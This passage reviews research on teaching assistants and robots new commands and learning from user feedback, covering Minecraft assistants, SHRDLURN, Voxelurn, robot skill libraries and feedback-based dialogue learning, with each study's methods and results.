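Most newer assistants use a general language model instead of a specially trained parser. In *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), the model writes an ordinary chat reply that contains a command, for example to craft a stone pickaxe or check which blocks are missing from one level of a blueprint. Newer assistants still mostly use hand-written skills. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes an agent whose language model translates a player's request into a sequence of ready-made skills. The underlying software also lets the model write new code, so the agent isn't limited to a fixed set of actions, but a player may then have to find and fix mistakes in that code by hand.

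*Talking-to-Build* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work as CraftAssist did. With one prompt, the model extracts the goal, materials and steps from a request. With a second, it turns them into game commands, making up to five attempts if the output is invalid. Thirty players compared this assistant with typed commands that required exact coordinates. They rated their game experience at 3.36 with the assistant and 3.00 without it, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also rated the assistant as easier to use, but that difference was not statistically significant.

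An assistant can understand a request and still build it badly. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models from 2025 on 723 construction instructions, such as "Build a stone arch bridge." The models got the shape right only 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 99% for people on a smaller sample. They chose the right materials more often, 70% to 93% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate current abilities. Still, they qualify the 2019 view that carrying out a task is easy once the assistant knows what the player wants. That was true for CraftAssist because it built from stored blueprints, whereas these models had to design each structure themselves. The instructions left many details open and the models could not ask about them, but asking would not have prevented errors such as floating blocks.

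*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest modern counterpart to CraftAssist, an assistant based on GPT-4o that was tested with eight experienced players. The assistant sorts messages by type, splits a request into three to five subtasks, asks at most one question about a missing detail, and writes code for each subtask. In the paper's example of how it should work, a player says "remember this as weapon_storage" and later asks for a pickaxe. The assistant plans a trip to weapon_storage, asks whether the player wants iron or diamond, and saves the answer as a preference for similar requests.

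In the actual sessions, 71 of 216 subtasks failed, or 33%. The most common cause, at least for this model and these players, was faulty code, with 24 cases. Misunderstood context accounted for 7 failures and unclear references such as "the block I'm looking at" for 6. Five of the eight players got a failed task to work through conversation, by simplifying it, clarifying details or guiding the assistant through it, for instance by giving coordinates. But the assistant had a limited ability to apply corrections in later sessions, and one player complained, "If I correct it once, it should remember next time."

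## Teaching new commands by choosing and by defining

Players could teach CraftAssist the name of a shed, but not a new kind of command. Two slightly older systems from Stanford University, SHRDLURN and Voxelurn, learned commands from their users. In SHRDLURN, a person types a command and picks the result they meant from a list. In Voxelurn, a person can also define a new command using commands the computer can already carry out.

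### Learning from a choice

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) introduces SHRDLURN, a game based on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder and an assistant who use a language of four words. The player sees a row of stacks of coloured blocks and a goal arrangement. Only the computer can change the stacks, but it has no access to the goal, so the player has to type commands. The player can use any language because the computer starts with no vocabulary.

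It does start with a fixed set of actions. It can add a block of some colour to a set of stacks, or remove the top block from each stack in a set. It can pick out the set by the colour on top, by position (leftmost or rightmost), or by exclusion. For example, the logical form `remove(with(red))` removes the top block of every stack that has red on top. A turn has five steps:

1. The player types a command, such as "remove red".
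2. The computer generates candidate logical forms, starting with the shortest, and scores each one against the command.
3. It runs the best candidates on the current stacks and lists the resulting arrangements, highest score first.
4. The player scrolls to the intended arrangement and picks it, and the game continues from there.
5. The computer updates its scoring before the next command.

The scores come from a log-linear model:

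p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z)).

Here x is the command and z is a logical form. φ(x, z) lists the features, each pairing a word or short phrase from the command with a piece of the logical form, such as "remove" with `remove`. θ holds one weight per feature. For each candidate, the model adds the weights of its features and takes the exponential, then scales the results so that the probabilities of all candidates sum to 1. Before the first pick, every weight is zero, so the candidates are listed in arbitrary order.

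The player's pick identifies an arrangement but not the logical form behind it. If the only stack with red on top is also the leftmost one, `remove(with(red))` and `remove(leftmost(all()))` give the same result. The loss, which is the quantity that learning tries to reduce, therefore sums over every logical form that leads to the chosen arrangement y:

loss = −log Σ p(z | x) + λ‖θ‖₁, summing over all z that turn the current stacks into y.

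The second term penalizes the size of the weights, which keeps unhelpful features at zero. After each pick, the computer takes one step to reduce this loss, using AdaGrad, a method that gives each feature its own step size.

Suppose there were four candidates, each with probability 0.25, and only the two above produced the chosen arrangement. Together they have a probability of 0.5, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, before the penalty. The update raises the weights of features that are more common in these two candidates than across all four. This links "red" both to the colour and to the leftmost position. The next time a red block sits somewhere else, the player's pick will fit only one of the two, and the wrong link will weaken.

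Every available action appeared somewhere in the first 125 results, so one pick can give up to 7 bits of information, far more than a right/wrong score. The drawback is that the player has to scroll through the results to find the right action.

### Reasoning about what else the player could have said

During development, Wang and colleagues noticed that after the computer had learned "remove red", it responded to "remove cyan" by removing red again. After the user's first pick, it had linked the word "remove" to everything in the correct logical form, including the colour red. People would be unlikely to make this mistake. They would reason that "remove cyan" probably means something else, because someone who wanted red removed would have said "remove red" again. Psychologists have observed similar behaviour in children, who tend to reject a second name for an object and apply it to a new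 object instead.

The researchers added this reasoning with a pragmatic listener, a model that interprets a sentence by considering why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Their worked example has three stages, shown from left to right:

| Command | Action | Literal listener | Imagined speaker | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "remove red" | Red goes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| "remove red" | Cyan goes | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
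| "remove red" | Other actions | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| "remove cyan" | Red goes | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| "remove cyan" | Cyan goes | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| "remove cyan" | Other actions | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The literal listener is the log-linear model after one lesson. It gives "remove cyan" a 60% chance of meaning that red should go.

Given an action, the imagined speaker chooses between the two commands in proportion to how well the literal listener would understand each. Each command's probability is the literal listener's number for that action under that command, divided by the sum of its numbers under both. For removing red, the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the speaker would say "remove cyan" with probability 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 0.43. For removing cyan, the speaker would say "remove cyan" with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67.

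The pragmatic listener then scores how well each action explains the command by dividing each of the speaker's numbers for that command by their total. For "remove cyan", the probability of removing red falls from 0.60 to 0.24, and the probability of removing cyan rises from 0.20 to 0.38, which is only enough to tie for most likely. The reasoning makes the old meaning less likely, but the player still has to teach the new one.

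The example treats all commands and actions as equally likely beforehand. In the game, the computer estimates how common each action is. It compares a command only with those the player has already typed, since it cannot consider every possible sentence. Pragmatic reasoning changes the order of the list but not the weight updates.

Wang and colleagues paid 100 people $3 each to play through 50 tasks, which produced 10,223 commands. Every player started with an untrained computer. The researchers measured online accuracy, the share of commands for which the player picked the computer's top-ranked result. The computer made each prediction before learning from the player's pick.

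| Learner | 10 best players | 50 best players | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises whole commands | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Log-linear model | 48.6% | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| Log-linear model with pragmatics | 52.8% | 45.8% | 33.8% |

Splitting commands and logical forms into parts helped far more than pragmatics did. The researchers describe the ten best players' gain from pragmatics as 8%, but this is relative to an accuracy of 48.6%, and the absolute gain is 4.2 percentage points. The averages imply that the lower 50 players gained almost nothing from pragmatics, since their accuracy was about 22% with or without it.

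This is because the imagined speaker is consistent and real players often are not. If someone says "remove red" and later "discard red", the pragmatic listener assumes the new wording has a new meaning and ranks the right action lower. This reduced accuracy for some players. No theory of cooperative speakers can help with another 22 players, who taught the computer no real language. They typed single letters or phrases like "how are you" and finished the game mostly by scrolling.

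### Players adapt to the machine

Many players changed their language as they played. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", and someone who alternated between "remove" and "discard" settled on "remove". One player used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and in none of the last 75. Five players invented languages that were more precise and consistent than ordinary English, and one played in Polish.

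This adaptation helped because the computer treated anything between two spaces as one word. A player who wrote "orangeonorangerightmost" therefore had to scroll through 14 results per command on average, compared with about 3 for the best players. Players who described the result they wanted ("red orange red") instead of the action also did badly. Seven of the ten best players used numbers, which the computer's logical forms did not contain. The computer could still learn that "pos 1" meant the leftmost stack, and numbers worked as long as the player referred only to the stacks at the two ends.

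The accuracy figures therefore reflect learning by both the system and the person, who accounted for some of the improvement within a game. Relying on the person to adapt is reasonable in a game that takes an hour, but it is harder to justify for a household robot that several people have to talk to, because each of them would need to learn how it responds.

### Teaching by definition

Choosing from a list stops working when there are too many possible results. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) wanted people to build free-form structures, such as castles and animals, out of coloured cubes. A small palm tree fits into a box of 3 × 3 × 4 cubes. Each of the 36 positions has about ten possible colours, so the box has roughly 10³⁶ possible contents, while a list is practical only up to a few dozen options.

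Their system, Voxelurn, therefore starts with a small programming language, the core language, which contains commands such as `add red top` and `repeat 3 [add red top]`. Users extend it by defining new commands:

1. The user types a command.
2. If the computer finds one or more interpretations, it shows the results, and the user picks one as in SHRDLURN.
3. If it finds none, or the user rejects them all, it asks for a definition.
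4. The user defines the command as a series of other commands. If the computer doesn't understand one of these, the user defines that one in the same way.
5. If a command in the definition is ambiguous, the user picks the intended meaning, so the new command does not inherit the ambiguity.

Users can also build something first and then name the steps. They cannot redefine the core language. When the researchers allowed this, "red" came to mean many different colours, and the confusion spread to every command that used the word.

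One user's palm tree shows how definitions build on each other. The entries in code style belong to the core language.

| Command | Definition |
|---|---|
| "add palm tree" | "brown trunk height 3", then "go to top of tree", then "add leaves here" |
| "brown trunk height 3" | "add brown top 3 times" |
| "add brown top 3 times" | `repeat 3 [add brown top]` |
| "go to top of tree" | `select very top of has color brown` |
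| "add leaves here" | "select all sides", then `add green` |
| "select all sides" | `select left or right or front or back` |

After this, "add palm tree" is a single command that can be used to define a beach. The intermediate commands remain available, so someone who wants a tree with different leaves can reuse the trunk.

### From one definition to a rule

A definition would be of little use if it covered only the exact words in it. Suppose a user defines "add red top times 3" as `repeat 3 [add red top]`. The computer looks for parts of the new command that also occur in the definition, and replaces them with slots. In this case it can produce two rules:

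- "add [colour] [direction] times [number]" means `repeat [number] [add [colour] [direction]]`
- "[action] times [number]" means `repeat [number] [action]`

With the first rule, the computer can interpret "add blue left times 5". With the second, it can repeat any action, including ones that users define later. The user wrote only concrete values, without the variables a programmer would use.

The difficulty is deciding which parts to replace. Suppose someone defines "add red left and here" as `add red left; add red`, meaning one red block to the left and another at the current position. The longest part the command and its definition share is "add red left". Replacing it produces the rule that "[action] and here" means `[action]; add red`. If a user then says "add blue top and here", the computer will place a blue block on top and a red one at the current position, although the user never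 mentioned red. The correct rule replaces only the colour and the direction.

Voxelurn handles this by trying two kinds of rule for each definition. The conservative kind replaces only colours, numbers and directions. The other kind makes whichever set of replacements scores highest under the current model, and these may include replacements of whole actions. If users keep rejecting a rule's results, its score falls, and the same definition might produce a different rule next time. Users' choices therefore still matter in Voxelurn, because they correct the generalisations the computer draws from definitions.

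Some commands never generalised. The numbers in "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here" did not match anything in the command's definition, so the computer had nothing to turn into slots. In "black 10x10x10 frame", the computer failed to separate the numbers from each other.

### A community builds a vocabulary

To test Voxelurn, Wang and colleagues first asked online workers to copy a fixed structure, which made them learn some of the core language. Seventy passed, and 42 of these went on to build whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, with an average of 6.5 commands in each and a maximum of 96. The computer started with fewer than 100 rules and derived 2,817 more from these definitions. All users shared one vocabulary, so anyone could use what someone else had taught.

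By the end, people had largely stopped using the core language. Commands that depended on taught rules made up 72.9% of all accepted commands and 85.9% of the last 10,000. Commands also came to stand for longer programs, which suggests that users were building on earlier definitions as well as renaming things.

Many of the definitions people taught were abbreviations, such as "l" or "<" for selecting the position to the left, so the taught language was not necessarily closer to ordinary English. Others rearranged the syntax ("go down and right"), and some named whole objects ("dancer", "deer leg back"). The researchers paid bonuses to people whose definitions others used, so participants may have taught more than a product's customers would. No group of builders was restricted to the core language, so the experiment shows that people preferred their own vocabulary but not how much time it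 saved them.

Sharing definitions also made commands more ambiguous. A core command has one interpretation, but commands in the experiment had 8.73 on average, and users had to choose among them. The computer learns a weight for each author, which reflects how often people accept the results of that author's rules. One person who defined many concepts as single short words received the most negative weight it learned. A definition like "l" is convenient for its author but can get in the way when someone else uses the letter for something different.

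Voxelurn's remedy was to share the rules among users but personalise their ranking. It learned a weight for each pair of author and user, so it could rank one author's definitions higher for a particular user and another's lower. Some pairs ended up with large positive weights and others with large negative ones. This is more flexible than SHRDLURN's private vocabularies, which keep users from being affected by each other's habits but require each of them to start from nothing.

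### Definitions without a rigid grammar

Voxelurn's rules match exact words, so a robot that learned to "wash the coffee mug" by such rules may fail at "clean the mug". *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020) addressed this with a neural network that looks for stored commands similar in meaning to the new one. The system first replaces objects with blanks, so "wash the coffee mug" becomes "wash the [object]", and a lesson about washing a mug also covers washing a tomato. If no stored command is close enough, the simulated robot says it doesn't understand, which prompts the user to teach it. Given the same unfamiliar request, an ordinary neural translation model had the robot try to open the mug.

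In their system, when a command fails, the user completes the task with simpler commands and then marks which of those steps the failed command should have triggered. Users completed complex tasks more efficiently with this system than with the ordinary neural model, but on simple tasks the two performed about the same. The researchers also had trouble persuading people to teach at all. Breaking a job into steps takes effort now and helps later only if the robot reliably remembers them, and users did not trust it enough to try.

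Language models remove much of the remaining rigidity. In *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), a user works with a robot arm to fill gift bags and asks it to "pack the candy in the bag". The language model finds no function called "pack" and asks the user to teach it. The user says to pick up the candy, go above the bag and drop it. The model then writes a new function:

`pack(obj)` = `pickup(obj); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()`

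As in Voxelurn, the system turns a concrete value, the candy, into a slot. The bag stays fixed, so the function packs any object but only into that bag. Eight people taught the robot 17 such behaviours in total, and needed to supervise it 22.1% less than versions that allowed less teaching or none. Spoken definitions account for only part of this reduction, because users could also click on objects in a camera image to teach the robot where those objects were.

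Defining can also help fix mistakes. In *ANPL* (Huang, Nan and colleagues, 2023), a programmer writes the outline of a program in code and describes the missing parts in English for a language model to fill in. If one part is wrong, the programmer can break it into smaller parts without changing the rest. Nineteen programmers solved 75.0% of 400 visual puzzles this way, compared with 58.4% when they worked with the same model directly.

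In *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2025) let users define a skill and extend it later. A user describes the skill, and the language model proposes a function name and parameters, such as `stack_blocks(blocks, start_pose)`. It then writes the code and runs it in simulation while the user watches and comments. Once the skill works, the user sets harder variations, and the system retests the earlier tasks to check that they still succeed. Building a toy house took 12 skills, five of which came from the robot's basic set or from earlier tasks. The robot completed the house in 80% of attempts in simulation and 70% with a real arm, while two end-to-end models never completed it, even in simulation.

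### The same name for different skills

Language models understand many more wordings than Voxelurn did, but they cannot tell in advance what a particular user means by a word. In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) showed 26 people the same video of a robot bagging three items and asked them to teach it whatever commands they would want for that job. The participants taught 39 behaviours under 33 different names. Five people used the most popular name, "pack", but they taught three different sequences of actions under it. If the five had shared one vocabulary, the robot would have packed in a way that some of them had not asked for.

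In a second study, nine people packed lunch bags with a robot that they had taught beforehand and that could suggest the next step itself. They took 11.6 minutes on average, compared with 19.0 minutes with a version of Vocal Sandbox. Adding the 5.6 minutes of preparation brings the first figure to 17.2 minutes, which removes most of the advantage for a job of three bags. The advantage would grow with more bags, since the preparation happens only once. For rare tasks, writing a definition takes more effort than it saves if nobody uses it again.

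### Skills that nobody had to define

One response is to spare users the work of defining commands. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) stores the programs a language model writes to carry out a user's requests in a robot simulator. After each new program, an algorithm searches the collection for recurring sequences of actions and turns each into a single command. A language model then names these commands, for example `hand_object_to_user`, and can use them in later programs. Users neither write nor approve the definitions. A second language model decides which programs are good enough to store, so a mistake it overlooks can become part of a command.

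Twelve people with little or no experience of programming or robotics tried SkillComposer and a simpler system that had no checking or learned skills. To rearrange objects on a table, they needed an average of 1.9 requests with SkillComposer and 5.8 with the simpler system, and their success rates were 92% and 50%, respectively. As in SHRDLURN, people adapted to the simpler system, gradually learning to give it one small step at a time.

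Most of the improvement in success seems to have come from the checking. When Woods and Seifi tested the parts separately, learned skills alone barely changed the success rate. The skills mainly shortened programs, from 10.4 to 5.5 commands on multi-step feeding tasks. On spatial tasks, the checked system succeeded 76% of the time without learned skills and 40% with them, although results varied widely between runs.

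Other systems derive skills from the conversation. *AutoSkill* (2026) identifies recurring procedures in a user's dialogue with a language model and writes them into skill files, a standard text format that many agents can load. Like Voxelurn's definitions, these skills have names and users can share them, and people can read and revise them. The survey *SoK* (2026) includes a case study in which skills curated by people worked better than those generated by agents, which is a reason to keep users involved. It also documents an attack through a public marketplace for skills.

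### When the library gets large

As a vocabulary grows, the right command becomes harder to find. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) tested how well language models choose a skill from a library by reading short descriptions. Accuracy held steady up to a certain library size, then dropped sharply. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, gives the accuracy as 96% to 98% for libraries of 16 to 32 skills, 78% for 128 and 64% for 256. Similarity between skills was central to the decline, so several users' versions of "pack" would probably reduce accuracy more than the same number of unrelated skills. Sorting skills into categories and having the model choose a category first restored some of the accuracy.

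The library size at which performance drops varies widely. *SkillCoach* (2026) added real shared skill files to the ones that a task required. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose clearly worse once there were 26 or 27 irrelevant skills, while another model did so only at about 194. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance had already dropped with ten skills in the library and then changed little up to 30. The agents in that study rarely picked a wrong skill but mostly failed to use any, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the other skills at random and few resembled the right one. To the person who taught the skill, the agent seems to have forgotten it.

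Meng and colleagues let users mention a skill in a hint if the robot overlooks it. With automatic search and hints, the robot succeeded in 93% of attempts at six long building tasks. With a random half of its skills in the model's input instead, it succeeded in 66%, though that half may have lacked some of the skills it needed. Hints require users to remember which skills they have taught and what they called them, which gets harder as the library grows, and harder still when other people wrote the definitions.

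## Learning from a teacher's reply

Defining a command takes deliberate effort, but people reply to an agent's mistakes anyway. If a program says that Mary is in the bedroom, someone may answer "No, the answer is kitchen". The program receives this as ordinary text, with no score and no label marking "kitchen" as the right answer. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at Facebook, later Meta, developed several ways to learn from such replies. Their models were small by today's standards, but work on large language models has returned to one of their main ideas, training a model to predict the reply.

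### Ten kinds of supervision

Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, compared ten ways to teach a program to answer questions. Some questions were about very short stories, such as one in which Mary goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen. The table adapts the paper's examples to a learner that says "bedroom" when the teacher asks where Mary is. Here, a reward is a signal outside the text, like a nod, that the teacher gives only for right answers.

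| Supervision | What the learner receives | Right answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Expert to imitate | An expert student's answer: "kitchen" | Not needed |
| Yes or no | "No, that's incorrect" | All |
| Answer supplied | "No, the answer is kitchen" | All |
| Hint | "No, they are downstairs" | All |
| Supporting fact | "No, because Mary travelled to the kitchen" | All |
| Partial rewards | "No, the answer is kitchen" | Half |
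| Text only | "No, the answer is kitchen" | None |
| Mixture | Sometimes the expert's answer, sometimes yes or no | All |
| Asking for the answer | "No, that's not right", then "Kitchen" after the learner asks for help | All |
| Asking for a fact | "No, that's not right", then the relevant fact after the learner asks for help | All |

The answers in the training data came from a fixed policy, not from the model being trained. The policy was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time, which made it possible to compare training methods on data from more and less accurate students.

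### Imitation and forward prediction

The simplest training method is imitation, in which the model learns to give whatever answer appears in the data, right or wrong. Reward-based imitation copies only the rewarded answers. Neither method uses the teacher's words. Forward prediction uses them instead of the rewards, training the model to predict what the teacher will say next.

Weston used a memory network, a neural network that looks up relevant sentences in a stored text. For forward prediction, it works in four steps:

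1. The network turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers), compares it with each sentence of the story, and adds in the sentences that match. The resulting vector *u* represents the question together with the relevant facts.
2. It compares *u* with each candidate answer *y*ᵢ and assigns the candidate a probability *p*ᵢ. This step is a form of attention, since candidates with higher probabilities count for more in what follows.
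3. It adds up the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and attaches a marker β to the answer *a* that the learner actually gave: *o* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ + β[*a* = *y*ᵢ]). The square bracket is 1 for the learner's answer and 0 for every other candidate.
4. It combines *o* with *u* and uses the result to choose the teacher's reply from a list of possible replies.

The formula in step 3 can also be written as *o* = Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + *p*ₐβ, so the strength of the marker equals the probability that the network assigns to the learner's answer. Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02. The marker's strength is then 0.9 if the learner said "kitchen", but only 0.02 if the learner said "bedroom". The network can then learn that "Yes, that's right!" follows a strong marker and "No" follows a weak one.

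Now suppose the network wrongly gives "bedroom" the highest probability. When the learner says "bedroom", the network predicts approval, but the teacher says no. Training reduces this error by moving probability away from "bedroom". After training, the network skips steps 3 and 4 and answers new questions with its most probable candidate.

This procedure trains the network to predict the teacher's replies, without marking "yes" as better than "no". The network still learns right answers, because whether the teacher approves of an answer depends on what the right answer is. If the teacher also states the right answer, as in "No, the answer is kitchen", the network has to predict that too.

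### What each kind of reply taught

The table shows what percentage of test questions about the stories each method answered correctly after training on 1,000 questions. The three numbers in each cell are for fixed policies that were right 50%, 10% and 1% of the time.

| Supervision | Imitation | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert to imitate | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 23 / 30 / 29 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
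| Yes or no | 79 / 28 / 21 | 99 / 92 / 91 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 96 |
| Answer supplied | 83 / 37 / 25 | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 98 |
| Hint | 85 / 23 / 22 | 99 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Supporting fact | 84 / 24 / 27 | 100 / 96 / 83 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Partial rewards | 90 / 22 / 22 | 98 / 81 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 99 |
| Text only | 90 / 34 / 19 | 20 / 22 / 29 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
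| Mixture | 90 / 89 / 82 | 99 / 98 / 98 | 28 / 64 / 67 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| Asking for the answer | 85 / 30 / 22 | 99 / 89 / 83 | 23 / 15 / 21 | 95 / 90 / 84 |
| Asking for a fact | 86 / 25 / 26 | 99 / 96 / 84 | 23 / 30 / 48 | 97 / 95 / 91 |

The most striking result is in the text-only row, where forward prediction reached 99% without rewards, even though the student was right only 1% of the time. Reward-based imitation had no rewarded answers to copy and did little better than guessing.

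The network learned much less from plain yes-or-no replies, and with the worst student, forward prediction reached only 30% accuracy. Almost every reply to that student was "no", which the network could predict without knowing where anyone was. Accuracy with the 50% student also fell, from 93% to 68%, when Weston made "bathroom" half of the student's wrong answers instead of spreading them evenly over the options. Presumably the network could often predict a "no" just by noticing that word. Forward prediction also failed when the learner had to ask for help, because the useful reply then came two turns after the answer.

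The other set of questions, with roughly 96,000 for training, was about films, and every method did worse on it. In the text-only condition, forward prediction scored 60%, 53% and 58% with the three students, compared with 80% for imitating an expert. Combining forward prediction with reward-based imitation worked best here too. The combination averaged 69%, 60% and 50% across the ten kinds of supervision, while reward-based imitation alone averaged 52%, 38% and 34%.

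In all these tests, a script generated the teacher's replies, with only six ways of saying an answer was right and six of saying it was wrong. The student also never improved, so the mix of "yes" and "no" in the data stayed the same.

### When the learner's own answers become the data

Later in 2016, Li, Miller and colleagues removed both simplifications in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*. They first had the model answer the questions itself, learn from the scripted replies, and answer again. The table shows its accuracy on the story questions over six such iterations, with rewards for half of the right answers.

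| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 74% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Forward prediction | 99% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 29% |
| Forward prediction, 25% random answers | 96% | 88% | 94% | 26% | 64% | 99% |
| Forward prediction, 50% random answers | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Forward prediction, balanced replies | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
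| Both methods combined | 99% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 97% |

By the third iteration, the model trained with forward prediction answered every question correctly, so the teacher always replied "yes". The model could then predict the next reply without using the question, and training on those replies made its accuracy collapse. Its new mistakes brought back the "no" replies, its accuracy recovered, and the cycle began again.

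Li and colleagues found two remedies. One is exploration, in which the model answers at random some of the time, so it keeps making mistakes to learn from. This worked when half of the answers were random, but not when only a quarter were. Random answers are harmless in a simulator, but a person would not put up with an assistant that guesses half the time. The other remedy, balancing, avoids this problem. It groups past replies by type and trains equally on each group, so "no" stays common in the training data even after it becomes rare in conversation.

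With reward-based imitation, a model updated after every small batch of questions could get stuck repeating a few answers that had earned rewards, unless it also explored other answers.

### Replies from people

The same group then replaced the script with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A model trained on 1,000 film questions with known answers got 33.3% of new questions right. It answered 10,000 more questions, and workers wrote a reply to each answer. Their replies were more varied than the scripted ones. For example, when the model named a genre instead of a writer, one worker pointed out the confusion and suggested two writers.

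Forward prediction on these replies alone reached 35.8%. Reward-based imitation reached 37.5% when every right answer among the 10,000 earned a reward. Combining the two reached 43.1% with no new rewards, and adding all the rewards raised this only to 44.1%. A model trained on 5,000 questions with known answers scored 42.9%, so the 10,000 replies helped about as much as 4,000 extra labelled answers.

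The content of the replies also mattered here. The combination scored 38.2% with scripted yes-or-no replies, 47.3% with scripted replies that always supplied the answer, and between the two with the workers' replies. But the workers could see the correct answer while writing and were instructed to give feedback. Someone who asks an assistant a real question usually does not know the answer, and can at best say that a reply looks wrong.

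Learning is also easier when the learner can choose from a list of possible answers. In *Listen, Interact and Talk*, Zhang, Yu and Xu (2017) instead had a learner compose its own sentences about objects around it, such as where an apple was. With rewards alone, it never learned to speak, because random words almost never form a correct sentence. When it learned to predict the teacher's next sentence, its accuracy was 70% to 84%, depending on the test, but it tended to copy the teacher, including words like "yes" and "no" that a student should not repeat. Training with both prediction and rewards raised accuracy to 89% to 99%.

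### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Small talk has no answer key. "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross" are both reasonable replies to the same question, and nobody is there to act as a teacher. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding chatbot" for this setting. Hancock had earlier led the work on turning annotators' explanations into labelling rules. After each message from the user, the chatbot does the following:

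1. It estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the recent conversation, including the message itself. "What are you talking about?" is a bad sign.
2. If the estimate is above 0.5, it carries on talking and stores the user's message as an example of what a person would say at that point.
3. If the estimate is below 0.5, it says "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stores the answer with the conversation that led up to the mistake. It then asks for a new topic.
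4. From time to time, developers retrain it on everything it has stored.

In a sample of 200 answers from step 3, 53% were usable replies as they stood, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The others were suggestions ("you could say..."), instructions ("answer the question about having children!") or lists of options, so the chatbot does not simply repeat the answers. As in forward prediction, the model learns to predict this feedback as a separate task, with a special symbol to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. The two tasks share weights, so improvement on one carries over to the other.

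The researchers tested how often the model picked a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates after training on a small or a large set of conversations between people.

| Added to the conversations between people | 20,000 examples | 131,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
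| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

On average, 20,000 feedback answers helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, which makes sense because every answer concerns something the chatbot got wrong. Conversations between people were still better data. Adding 20,000 human examples to the small set raised accuracy to 36.2%, and adding 40,000 feedback answers instead raised it only slightly more, to 36.7%. These accuracies are for picking one reply out of 20, which is much easier than holding a conversation. With 10,000 candidates, the best model chose the right reply only 2.8% of the time.

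The method depends on estimating the user's satisfaction accurately. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated conversations identified dissatisfied users with an F1 score of 84 out of 100. Asking whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say scored only 56, because it was often confident when it was wrong, and unsure when several replies would have been suitable. Recognising a mistake from the user's reaction is easier than predicting it. But the researchers had discarded cases rated 2 out of 5 to separate dissatisfied users (1) more clearly from satisfied ones (3 to 5), which probably made the task easier.

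The estimate of user satisfaction was also not good enough for the chatbot to learn from its own replies. When Hancock and colleagues also trained it on 32,000 of its replies that had apparently satisfied the user, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

In the sample conversations, the question sometimes drew answers of little use. One person, after a string of odd remarks about food, said the chatbot should have said "something that made sense about peanut butter". The early chatbot also asked its question after roughly a third of users' messages, changing the subject each time. Paid workers tolerate that better than customers would. Later research has looked more closely at when a question is worth the interruption.

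### Which feedback helps most

By 2022 chatbots could search the internet, so a bad reply could have several causes. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared different kinds of feedback on the same conversations. The researchers asked 152 people what they would want from a chatbot and collected 1,108 tasks, from finding healthy recipes to choosing gravel for a driveway. Other workers then tried to complete these tasks with a chatbot and marked each of its replies as good or bad. If a reply was bad, they wrote what was wrong with it and said whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the search results or something else. Depending on the fault, they also supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply.

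The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this data. The table shows the share of replies that people then rated as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad marks | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by people | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the part that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
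| Good/bad marks and corrections to the part that failed | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to the part that failed were the best single kind of feedback for both chatbots. They identify which step went wrong, a credit assignment problem that a better final reply does not solve. For example, if the chatbot searched for the wrong thing, a well-written answer does not show it what to search for.

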